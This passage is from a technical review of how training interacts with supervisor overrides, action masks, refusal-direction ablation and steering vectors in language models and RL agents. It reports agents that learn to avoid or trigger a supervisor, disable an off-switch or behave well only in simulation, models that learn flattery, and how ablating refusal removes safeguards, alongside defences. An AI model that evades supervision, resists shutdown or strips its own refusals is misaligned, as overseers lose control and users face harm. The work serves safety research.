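| Empirical Sarsa | The one that took place | Yes | No | Avoids the overseen task |
| Evolution strategy | None: uses total reward | Yes | No | Behaves well only in the simulation |

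No algorithm got both grid worlds right, because each either accounts for modifications or ignores them. The Virtual Sarsa runs were less stable than the table suggests, since some switched back and forth between strategies in the off-switch world.

The developer can change what the algorithms learn by changing which action is logged. If the whisky log records the action the agent intended instead of the random one that replaced it, the replacement becomes part of the environment's response to the intended action. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would then learn to avoid the whisky. By the same reasoning, they would learn to disable the switch in the off-switch world if the log recorded intended actions.

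In the simulation test, the agent could do a task for real or in a simulation, and the reward in both versions had a flaw it could exploit. Before the real task, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and stopped the agent if it exploited the flaw in the simulation. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, although they earn the least, because their behaviour exposes the flaw to the supervisor.

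### Which tokens enter the loss

In a language model, the state is the prompt and the text generated so far, and the action is the next token. The virtual policy is the model's own distribution over next tokens, and the empirical policy is the distribution of tokens that end up in the transcript. A pipeline can combine the two policies in several ways.

Return to the model that flatters half the time, and suppose a supervisor catches 90% of its flattering answers and delivers a plain answer instead. Flattery then makes up 5% of delivered answers. If flattery earns $D$ more than a plain answer, and the update subtracts the mean reward, the initial push on $w$ depends on what the developer logs:

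| What the update uses | Push towards flattery |
|---|---|
| The delivered answer, copied without a reward | −0.45 |
| The delivered answer with its reward | $0.048D$ |
| The model's own attempt with the delivered answer's reward | $0.025D$ |
| The model's own attempt with a reward for that attempt | $0.25D$ |

Copying the delivered answers leads to absorption. Scoring the model's own attempts instead corresponds to Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, because training then ignores the supervisor. This doesn't reward the model for getting around the supervisor, but the model learns to flatter as fast as it would without one.

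If the model's attempt is credited with the reward for the delivered answer, training can reinforce behaviour that the reward penalises. Suppose a plain answer from the model earns 1, a flattering one earns 0, and the supervisor's replacement earns 1.2 because a stronger model wrote it. If the supervisor replaces 90% of flattering attempts, a flattering attempt earns $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$ on average, more than a plain one. The model therefore learns to flatter in order to trigger the supervisor. The delivered answers would hide much of this change because the supervisor replaces most of the flattery.

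Ma and colleagues use the empirical policy to show why a policy gradient learns nothing directly from tokens that a supervisor replaced. Suppose the supervisor takes over with probability $g$ in a given state and then follows a fixed policy $\pi_I$. Then

$$\tilde\pi = g\,\pi_I + (1-g)\,\pi, \qquad \nabla \log \tilde\pi = \frac{(1-g)\,\pi}{\tilde\pi}\,\nabla \log \pi$$

The fraction is the probability that the model, not the supervisor, produced the token. If the supervisor steps in half of the time and gives a token probability 0.9, while the model gives it 0.1, the token counts for a tenth of its normal weight. If the supervisor always steps in at a given state, $g$ is 1 and the gradient there is zero. The model therefore gets the least training where the supervisor steps in most, and Ma and colleagues note that it can remain unreliable there. They describe a common remedy from earlier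 work on navigation, which is to add an imitation loss that trains the model towards the supervisor's actions on the replaced steps.

The supervisor still affects training when replaced tokens are left out, because the tokens before a replacement get credit or blame for the final reward. If users dislike the supervisor's standard refusal, the update makes the text that tended to come before it less likely. The model may learn to avoid the subject, or to approach it in words that the supervisor doesn't recognise. Empirical Sarsa similarly learns to avoid supervised states. PPO's value model has the same effect when it learns from supervised transcripts, because its predictions include the reward lost to later replacements.

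Discarding whole answers because a supervisor replaced them is a form of screening, and it is not neutral either. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to bias an agent.

Ma and colleagues avoid the missing gradient by using an off-policy algorithm that learns a value for each action. It stores the actions actually taken, and the policy learns to prefer those with high values, whoever chose them. In one test, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Without help, the agent learned to stand still and save energy. A controller written by a language model corrected the agent's actions between training steps 50,000 and 53,000, and the agent kept rocking the car after the corrections stopped. The agent absorbed the corrections because the corrected actions earned more reward. If the behaviour that a safety override blocks earns more reward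 than its replacement, learning from values gives the agent no reason to adopt the override.

### Short corrections from another model

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MINTRL*, put the intervener's tokens into the loss. In their maths experiments, the model being trained writes 512 tokens at a time. A second model reviews each chunk, up to four times per answer. If it finds a mistake, it cuts the text at the faulty step, writes up to 64 tokens of correction and returns control to the model. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ then contributes the loss

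$$\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \big(r(y) - \bar r_{\text{control}}\big)\right]^2$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the model before the update, and $\bar r_{\text{control}}$ is the average reward of uncorrected answers to the same prompt. The loss trains the change in the answer's probability to match its advantage. It doesn't contain the intervener's probabilities, so the method needs no importance weights.

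Chen and colleagues compared two ways of handling the corrections. One uses the formula as it stands. The other replaces $\log \pi_t$ with a constant $\kappa$ for each token the intervener wrote, because the model may have given those tokens very low probability. The constant matters for safety edits because it trains the model to imitate rare corrections even when the advantage is zero, whereas the original formula gives no push in that case. Suppose an answer has zero advantage and contains one correction token, to which the model gave probability 0.001. With $\kappa = -1$, the term inside the brackets starts at $\beta(-6.9 + 1) = -5.9\beta$, and training raises the answer's probability to close the gap.

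Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller of two models, averaged 35.5% on three maths contests with the constant and 29.6% without it. It averaged 17.7% with GRPO, and 25.2% with fine-tuning on the intervener's complete answers followed by GRPO. With Qwen3-4B, the constant version's lead over GRPO shrank to three points, and the version without the constant scored slightly below GRPO. When a model with extra information about the problem corrected a copy of itself, the version without the constant scored higher, at 52.3% against 48.5%.

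The researchers then varied how often the intervener could step in and how much it could write. The gains peaked when the intervener wrote roughly 2–4% of the tokens. Too much intervention gave worse results than none, consistent with their argument that a model learns poorly from text it would hardly ever write.

During training, the reward gap between corrected and uncorrected answers shrank towards zero, and the model's predictions on the intervener's tokens moved closer to the intervener's. This suggests that the model absorbed some of the corrections, although a better model also needs fewer corrections. These corrections helped the model earn reward, whereas an override that lowers reward would also lower the answer's advantage, and the same loss could then make the replacement text less likely. The 2–4% figure is therefore a reason to keep interventions short, but it is not a safe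 threshold for training on overrides.

### Taking a mask away after training

A mask usually works by replacing the logit of each forbidden action with a huge negative number. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example in which a model has four equally likely actions, chooses the first and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient on the four logits is 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If the third action is masked during both sampling and the gradient calculation, the gradient is 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. Because the masked action's logit gets zero gradient, training doesn't directly teach the model to avoid that action.

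They trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game, with a mask that allowed them to select only valid units, and then removed the mask. Results are averages over four runs:

| Map size | Reward with mask | Reward after removal | Invalid unit selections per game after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
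| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

A game lasts at most 200 steps, so on the larger maps most of the agents' actions were invalid. The agents still earned more than 40% of the reward. Agents trained with a penalty for invalid actions earned far less, with a reward of at most 1 on the three larger maps.

A pipeline can also mask the sampler but compute the update with unmasked probabilities, for example when someone installs the mask only in the inference engine. Huang and Ontañón found that, with the mask on, agents trained this way earned about as much as agents updated with masked probabilities, or more, but their policies changed much more abruptly between updates. On the largest map, they took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents updated with masked probabilities. Huang and Ontañón didn't test the agents trained on unmasked updates with the mask removed.

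In the two-answer example, masking flattery only in the sampler leaves none in the data, so fine-tuning on every answer pushes $w$ down without limit instead of stopping at −3.

One way to prepare a model for the mask's removal is to teach it what the mask does. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing networks with a mask and also trained them to predict which actions were valid. The networks scored 43.9 with the true mask and 43.2 when their own predictions replaced it. The performance of agents trained with only the mask collapsed without it. Learning to predict valid actions also reduced the correlation between the network's internal representations of valid and invalid situations from about 0.8 to 0.4.

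Zabounidis and colleagues also explain why training without a mask can do damage. Suppose an agent spends its early training in corridors, where going downstairs is impossible. Each update lowers the probability of going downstairs, and because the network shares weights across situations, the probability also falls at staircases that the agent hasn't reached yet. For a policy whose logits are linear in shared features, they prove that the probability at the first staircase is at most

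$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ is the accumulated push, which grows with the overlap between the features of corridors and staircases. A language model could suffer in the same way if training pushed against a word in harmful contexts and the effect spread to harmless ones. Masking the word in both passes avoids this, at the cost of teaching the model nothing about when the word is harmful.

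### How far the tabular results carry

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite table in which every action keeps occurring in every state. Language models don't fit this assumption, because they rarely see the same long text twice and an update on one text changes their behaviour on others. The proofs also don't cover policy gradients. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, on a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The less the policy favoured an action, the more likely the modification made it. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa settled on the action with reward 1 and earned −0.46 on average, while the evolution strategy adapted and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better actions and earned −0.54, less than the algorithms that ignore the modification.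 Langlois and Everitt leave the explanation to future work.

So the fact that Q-learning ignores an override is not enough reason to expect that a language model will. The question of whether the supervisor's effects enter the learning target still applies to language models, since a developer can answer it by reading the training code. There is also some evidence that larger learners get around supervision. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions.

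### What to log and what to train on

For every intervention, a pipeline should store the model's attempt, the text that replaced it, and a label for who wrote each token. It should also store the model's probabilities at sampling time and any mask applied. With only the final transcript, a developer can't tell which tokens the model wrote, and so can't choose whether to train on the replacements.

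If the override will stay on in deployment, the developer should leave the replaced tokens out of the loss and never give the model's own attempt the replacement's reward. If the attempt can safely be scored in private, the developer can use that score instead, which removes the incentive to avoid or trigger the supervisor. This is only acceptable if the reward doesn't favour the blocked behaviour, because otherwise the model would learn that behaviour as quickly as if there were no override.

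If the override is temporary, the developer should train the model to imitate the supervisor's replacements on the same prompts and partial answers that triggered the supervisor, because a policy gradient alone provides no signal there. For a mask, the equivalent is to train the model to predict which tokens the mask forbids. The developer should then test the model with the override or mask off, since a model can score well with it on and much worse without it, as in Huang and Ontañón's game.

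## Training a steered or ablated model with the edit left on

An ablation in the weights is part of the model in both passes, unlike a mask or an override. To test what ordinary further training does to such a model, Glass and colleagues wrote two different edits into the weights of five open models, trained the edited models, and measured their behaviour and weights.

### The edits and the training

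The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3-8B, SOLAR-10.7B and Qwen3-14B, all of which already followed instructions and refused most harmful requests. The first edit suppressed refusal. In the Llama models, the researchers removed the refusal direction completely. In Qwen and SOLAR, they weakened it by a different amount at each layer. They used an automatic search to find amounts that suppressed refusal while barely changing answers to harmless prompts.

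The second edit made answers shorter. It adds to each matrix instead of subtracting:

$$W' = W + a\,d\,d^\top W$$

This magnifies the component along $d$ that the model already produces, so it cannot create a behaviour from nothing. Glass and colleagues therefore measured it on prompts that ask for a very brief answer.

They then trained each edited model in one of two ways, both of which could change every weight. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions with model-written answers. They estimate that about 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are refusals, or roughly 260 of these examples. The second was about 420 steps of PPO on prompts from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. During PPO, the edited model wrote its own answers, and a reward model gave harmful ones low scores. Both kinds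 of training slightly opposed the refusal ablation, though neither was an attack on the edits.

### How much of the behaviour came back

The researchers gave each model 100 harmful prompts, and a second language model judged which answers were refusals. From the refusal rate $R$ they calculated a preservation score:

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{R_{\text{base}} - R_{\text{ft}}}{R_{\text{base}} - R_{\text{steer}}}$$

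$R_{\text{base}}$ is the rate before the edit, $R_{\text{steer}}$ the rate after it, and $R_{\text{ft}}$ the rate after further training. A score of 1 means that the edit kept its full effect, and 0 means that refusal returned to its original level. For Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning, the score is

$$\frac{0.98 - 0.45}{0.98 - 0.04} = \frac{0.53}{0.94} = 0.56$$

so a little over half of the effect survived.

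| Model | $R$ before edit | $R$ after edit | $R$ after fine-tuning | $\mathcal{P}$, fine-tuning | $R$ after PPO | $\mathcal{P}$, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
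| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

On average, the ablation lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under PPO. Chance differences between runs are much smaller than this gap. Five repeats of the PPO run on Qwen gave refusal rates between 0.13 and 0.16.

For the brevity edit, the score uses mean answer length in tokens instead of the refusal rate. The edit cut the average length from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. After PPO, the average length was 59.4 tokens and the average score was 1.03. After supervised fine-tuning, they were 68.6 tokens and 0.73, but the score varied widely between models. All three Llama models kept the whole effect or more, Qwen kept 29% and SOLAR kept none. Qwen's answers were already short before the edit, so its score is based on a difference of under 14 tokens.

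Qwen and SOLAR were also the two models with only a partial refusal ablation, and they recovered the most refusal. A partial ablation leaves some signal along the refusal direction, which training could amplify. But these two models also lost most of the brevity edit, which had the same form in all five models, so the cause may be the models themselves rather than the kind of ablation.

### The control runs

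Glass and colleagues also fine-tuned the five unedited models to check whether the recovery was just a general increase in refusal from this fine-tuning. Those models' average refusal rate rose only from 0.90 to 0.94.

SOLAR's ablation still had some effect after training, although its score of −0.04 suggests that none remained. In the control, the same training raised the unedited SOLAR from 0.60 to 0.79, while the edited one reached only 0.62. An alternative score divides the gap between the two trained models by the edit's original effect. For SOLAR this gives 0.17/0.56, or 0.30, and the average over the five models rises from 0.31 to 0.38.

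For PPO, the researchers report a control only for brevity. After PPO, brief answers averaged 95.9 tokens in unedited models and 59.4 in edited ones, so the brevity came mainly from the edit. A refusal control would also have been useful, because unedited SOLAR refused only 60% of harmful prompts and running PPO on it could have shown whether this reward raises refusal at all. The fine-tuning experiments have no control for brevity, so it is unclear whether SOLAR's long answers came from compensation or whether training on OpenOrca would have lengthened its answers even without the edit.

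### What happened to the weights

If the behaviour came back, an obvious explanation would be that training had rebuilt what the edit removed. To check this, Glass and colleagues defined a vector recovery ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\|d^\top W_{\text{ft}}\| - \|d^\top W_{\text{steer}}\|}{\|d^\top W_{\text{orig}}\| - \|d^\top W_{\text{steer}}\|}$$

The row of numbers $d^\top W$ determines how strongly a matrix writes along $d$ for each input, and the double bars denote its length. A complete ablation makes $d^\top W_{\text{steer}}$ zero, and in that case $\rho$ is the row's length after training divided by its original length. The average $\rho$ over all 20 runs was 0.004, and no run reached 0.02.

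A row could regain some length without regaining its old contents, so they also calculated the share of the edit that training had cancelled. With $E$ for the change that the edit made and $U$ for the change that training made, that share is

$$-\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\|E\|^2}$$

where the angle brackets multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the results. If training had exactly undone half of the edit, $U$ would be $-E/2$ and the share would be 0.5. The largest share in any run was 0.79%.

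Recovery of behaviour and recovery of weights correlated at 0.23, which was not statistically significant. With only 20 runs, the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. Refusal recovered most in the run that cancelled the largest share of its edit, which was SOLAR after supervised fine-tuning.

Training changed the weights along $d$ by an average of 1.21% of their original size, compared with 0.55% along random directions. In the six runs with a complete ablation, though, the change along $d$ barely resembled the row that the edit had removed. The cosine between them was 0.071, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no resemblance.

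Small recovery values are less surprising given how little the weights moved. Undoing a complete ablation requires a change of 100% along $d$, but this training moved the weights by about half a percent along a typical direction. A much higher learning rate or a much longer run might give a different result.

The measurements also concern the size of the weights, not the signal they carry. Suppose harmful prompts shift a matrix's input in some direction, and the original row $d^\top W_{\text{orig}}$ had a cosine of only 0.05 with that shift, because most of the row responded to other things. A new row with 1.5% of the old length, pointing exactly along the shift, would restore 0.015/0.05, or 30%, of the old signal. The vector recovery ratio would be 0.015, and training would have cancelled less than 0.1% of the edit. Both values are within the range Glass and colleagues measured. Refusal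 could therefore still depend on the ablated direction, with different inputs writing to it. Ablating the same direction again after training would help settle this, because refusal would fall again if it still depended on that direction. The researchers expect it would not fall, but did not run the test.

### Why the edit may have survived PPO

The PPO runs are the closest match to a company training an edited model on the model's own outputs, and the edit survived them almost completely. This is probably because the edited models rarely produced a refusal for the reward to reinforce, which is the starvation effect in the two-answer example. At 256 answers per step, a run covers about 107,500 answers. If 0.1% of the prompts call for a refusal, that is about 108 prompts, and a model that refuses 6% of them would produce six or seven refusals. OpenOrca supplied roughly 260 refusals, regardless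 of how rarely the edited model refused.

Some pressure toward refusal remains even when the model produces few refusals, because PPO also lowers the probability of harmful answers that score worse than the value model predicted. This leaves more probability for other responses, including refusals. The pressure weakens as the value model learns to predict low scores on harmful prompts.

Other differences could explain the result equally well. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$ for PPO and $10^{-5}$ for supervised fine-tuning, and PPO changed the ablated models' weights along $d$ by 0.71%, compared with 2.13% for supervised fine-tuning. The prompts and the form of the opposing signal also differed. Glass and colleagues warn against treating the gap as an effect of the training method and make no formal comparison. They also did not vary the share of refusals in the data, so they could not determine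 how many refusals it takes to bring the behaviour back.

A fairer test would fine-tune two copies of the edited model with the same prompts and learning rate, one on the edited model's own answers and the other on the unedited model's answers. If starvation is the explanation, refusal should return only in the second copy.

### Routes around an ablation

It may seem odd that 260 examples could revive a behaviour while the edit stayed in place. But the model may still have information outside the ablated direction that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose a harmful prompt produces an activation of 4 along the refusal direction $d$ and 1 along another direction $e$, and the model refuses with a logit of

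$$1 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 1 - 2 = 2.2$$

which is a probability of 90%. Ablating $d$ removes the first term, so the logit falls to −1.8 and the probability to 14%. Fine-tuning on refusals can then raise the weight on $e$ from 0.2 to 4. The logit becomes 2 and the model refuses 88% of the time, although nothing along $d$ has returned. If an engineer now restored $d$, the logit would be 6 and the model would refuse almost every time, the same overshoot as in the two-answer example.

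Studies that steer or ablate refusal without further training give evidence that some models have such alternatives. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) describes a search through four models for the smallest set of components that reproduces most of the effect of steering refusal. In two of them, Mistral-3.2-Small and Qwen3-4B, steering only the components outside that set still produced 17.8% and 34.6% of the effect. GPT-OSS-20B depends even less on a single direction. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), ablating a direction measured at the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals. Ablating another direction removed 88%, but only by making the answers incoherent.

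There is also indirect evidence that small amounts of data can revive a behaviour that a model already has. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct completions, even from a different subject, suppressed emergent misalignment, the broad misalignment that models developed after fine-tuning on insecure code. Those models were not ablated, so the result supports the claim that recovery can be fast, but it does not show how an ablated model recovers.

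### Self-repair without training

Models can partly make up for an ablation immediately, with no change to the weights, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. A head's direct effect is how much its own output raises the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else in the model changes, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 should lower that logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete, and for the same head it varied widely from one token to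 the next.

Part of the self-repair came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Ablation usually shrinks the stream, so dividing by the smaller size leaves everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair of direct effects. Another part came from small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head's output and do so less once the head is ablated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports a similar mechanism in GPT-2 Small, where two heads that usually suppress the model's leading prediction accounted for 39% of the self-repair in one well-studied task.

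These studies left open whether the repairing parts switch on when something breaks or were active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were active all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in those neurons gradually. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1 the neurons behave normally, at 0 they no longer distinguish true from false, and at −1 their signal is reversed. Within this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the correct answer followed a straight line:

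$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$ (made-up values) contributes −1 in the normal model, so it works against the correct answer. When an ablation brings $\lambda$ to 0, it contributes +0.5. The component follows the same rule throughout, but someone who compared only those two points would conclude that a backup had switched on. Of 81 components that the central neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights, with a negative slope. The researchers had selected components whose output related to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion may differ elsewhere. In the cases they checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change, much less than Rushing and Nanda estimated for a different measure and different text.

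Something similar seems to happen with refusal. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) found refusal features that stay inactive until other features are suppressed.

Self-repair cannot by itself explain the recovery in the edited models. It takes effect immediately, so the average refusal rate of 0.06 after the edit already included its effect. The rise to 0.61 came from training. Self-repair is a plausible starting point for that rise, since training could strengthen counterweights and weak backups that already exist, which should take less data than building a new mechanism. This is still a hypothesis, because Ahmad and colleagues studied a single true-or-false task without training any model, and Glass and colleagues did not trace which parts of the model produced the recovered refusals. An earlier abstract of Glass and colleagues' paper, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning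 Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, states that fine-tuning develops alternate pathways, but the full paper leaves open whether recovery reuses old circuits or builds new ones.

A model can also recover partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards topics unrelated to the question, such as body positions in an answer about probability. In 3.8% of its answers, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer while the steering was still on. It never did this without steering. The rate was below 1% in four smaller models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, so such restarts probably played little part in the refusal results.

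In a large steered model, however, reinforcement learning could reward restarts. McKenzie and colleagues did not test this, but they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction. The model then restarted more often, but its restarts were no more successful.

### Refusal training with the ablation on

The clearest evidence that training can route a behaviour around an ablation comes from researchers who wanted that result. Attackers can disable refusal in an open model by ablating its refusal direction, and Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, trained models to refuse anyway. For each harmful prompt $x$ with a refusal $y$, their loss is on average

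$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,\ d\ \text{ablated}) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

so the ablation is on for half of the refusal training. The method adds ordinary training on harmless prompts with no ablation. Every four steps it also recalculates $d$ from the model's current activations, because training moves the direction.

The comparison that matters most here is with models that received the same refusal data but never had the ablation on during training. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully when the researchers ablated its refusal direction:

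| Model | Before training | Refusal training, ablation always off | Refusal training, ablation on half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

Ordinary refusal training had almost no effect on how Llama-3-8B behaved under ablation. Training on the same data with the ablation on cut harmful answers by four-fifths. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed. Ordinary training puts little pressure on the model to develop a new way of refusing because its usual refusal direction is still available. With that direction ablated, training can lower the loss only by using something else.

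The models that Glass and colleagues fine-tuned were in the second situation throughout training. Their training data contained far fewer refusals, roughly 260 in 262,144 examples, whereas Yu and colleagues used 5,000 harmful requests in a set of about 10,000. But the task was easier in one respect for the models Glass and colleagues trained, because the ablation removed a fixed direction and refusal could move to a neighbouring one, while Yu and colleagues kept removing the direction wherever it moved.

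Refusal training without an ablation halved Gemma's harmful answers, which suggests that an ablation is not always necessary. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, got a stronger effect by fine-tuning three models on long refusals that describe the topic neutrally, decline, and then explain why. After ablation, these models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests, while the original models refused 13% to 21%. The researchers suspect that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the behaviour in one direction and that longer ones spread it out. If so, the wording of OpenOrca's refusals, as well as their number, may have helped the edited models to recover.

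Disturbing a model during training does not always spread refusal out. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-2-7B trained with disturbances to its residual stream that were not aimed at the refusal direction. Refusal became more concentrated, and two directions accounted for about three-quarters of the variation between harmful and harmless prompts. When they ablated a direction calculated from the model itself, it refused 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the ordinary version. For spreading refusal out, it seems to matter that the training removes the particular direction refusal depends on.

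### Edits that make a model safer

Glass and colleagues ablated refusal, a safe behaviour, so its recovery made their models safer. Someone who ablates flattery or deception wants the behaviour to stay suppressed, and the refusal results apply to that case only by analogy. In both cases, the edit suppresses a behaviour that the training data contain or the reward favours. How often the data contain it depends on the behaviour. General instruction data include refusals, whereas developers usually filter out dangerous instructions. Flattery is harder to filter out and users may reward it, so training could counteract an edit against flattery more strongly than it did the refusal ablation.

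The analogy also depends on how many ways the model can produce the behaviour. Developers deliberately train chat models to refuse many kinds of request, so refusal may have more backup mechanisms than an accidental habit. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment to 0%, compared with 27.5% when the removed directions were random. That misalignment was a side effect of narrow training data and was not needed to lower the loss. Training therefore put little pressure on the model to find another way to produce it, whereas a reward for flattery would create that pressure.

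Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Glass and colleagues expect their edits to survive in the weights under LoRA, though they tested only full fine-tuning. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) gives some support, since it found that full fine-tuning damaged markedly more single-fact edits than LoRA did. But LoRA does not guarantee that a model won't compensate for an edit. In the refusal experiments, the edited behaviour was lost even though the edits survived in the weights, and Yu and colleagues used LoRA when they taught models to refuse without the refusal direction.

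Edited behaviour may be less durable than behaviour a model learned in its original training. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that GPT-2 XL lost more of its edited facts than of its original ones when it was fine-tuned on other tasks. If habits behave like facts, which they may not, fine-tuning would tend to bring back flattery rather than preserve an edit against it.

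These measurements all concern directions that were removed or amplified. None covers a steering vector added during both sampling and updates, which is how the company in the flattery example might train. The nearest test is by Chen and colleagues, who added a vector during supervised updates, mostly for maths and code and not for a safety behaviour. Steering code has a practical advantage over a weight edit because an engineer can calculate a new vector after training and replace the old one.

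## Training unedited weights on a steered or prompted model's outputs

If engineers install a steering vector only in the software that generates text, the update pass trains unedited weights on edited outputs. In the two-answer example, training on such outputs changed the weights until the model behaved as if the edit were applied. Edited and unedited text in that example could differ only in flattery, but a real vector or system prompt changes text in many small ways. Training on those small changes can teach the unedited model the edited behaviour even when nobody can see that behaviour in the training data.

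### Learning a trait from numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it to love owls. They have it continue lists of random numbers and discard every answer that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a student, which starts from the same weights, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. The student often names owls when asked for its favourite animal, and mentions them in answers to everyday questions.

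*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with cats. After training on 10,000 answers, students named cats an average of 67.7% of the time across six runs, up from 2.0% before training.

Part of the signal that carries the teacher's preference is how often the teacher writes each number. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number in the training lists with one drawn independently from the distribution of the teacher's first numbers. Small Pythia models still picked up 40–92% of the preference they gained from the original lists. Larger OLMo models picked up only 5–36%, so most of their signal probably came from how the numbers depended on the prompt and on each other.

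### The student learns the teacher's vector

Blank and colleagues explain the transfer with steering vectors. The teacher's vector is the average change that the system prompt makes to the original model's activations:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{orig}}(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h_{\text{orig}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

The student's vector is the average change that training makes, with a neutral prompt in both terms:

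$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_{\text{orig}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

The cosine between the two vectors rose steadily during training. For students that trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, it stayed near 0.1. The researchers then tested whether the vectors cause the transfer:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Steer the original model with $v_{\text{student}}$, without training | It expresses the trait much more often |
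| Reset the trained student's component along $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model's value | The trait loses more than half of its strength |
| Ablate $v_{\text{teacher}}$ while the prompted teacher writes the data | Students acquire almost none of the trait |
| Steer an unprompted model with $v_{\text{teacher}}$ while it writes the data | Students acquire the trait |

Ablating the preference's direction while the teacher generated the data stopped the preference from reaching the student, but filtering the text did not. This is the most useful result for someone who runs a pipeline. The ablation also worked when the teacher's preference came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt.

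Adding the vector to the original model makes the data easier to predict, so training leads to weight changes that imitate the vector. When Blank and colleagues added $v_{\text{teacher}}$ at half strength, the model's average loss per token on the cat teacher's numbers fell from 0.727 to 0.682, about a third of the reduction that the full system prompt gives.

If this is right, the vector doesn't need to mean anything. The researchers tested this by steering teachers with random vectors and with vectors for traits such as talking like a pirate, then training each student on 100,000 number lists. Every student's activations moved along its teacher's vector, even when the vector was random. But a student's behaviour shifted towards a trait only when the vector could also produce that trait in the original model. An imperfectly estimated safety vector contains components unrelated to the behaviour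 engineers want to change, and a student can be expected to learn those too.

### Predicting what will transfer

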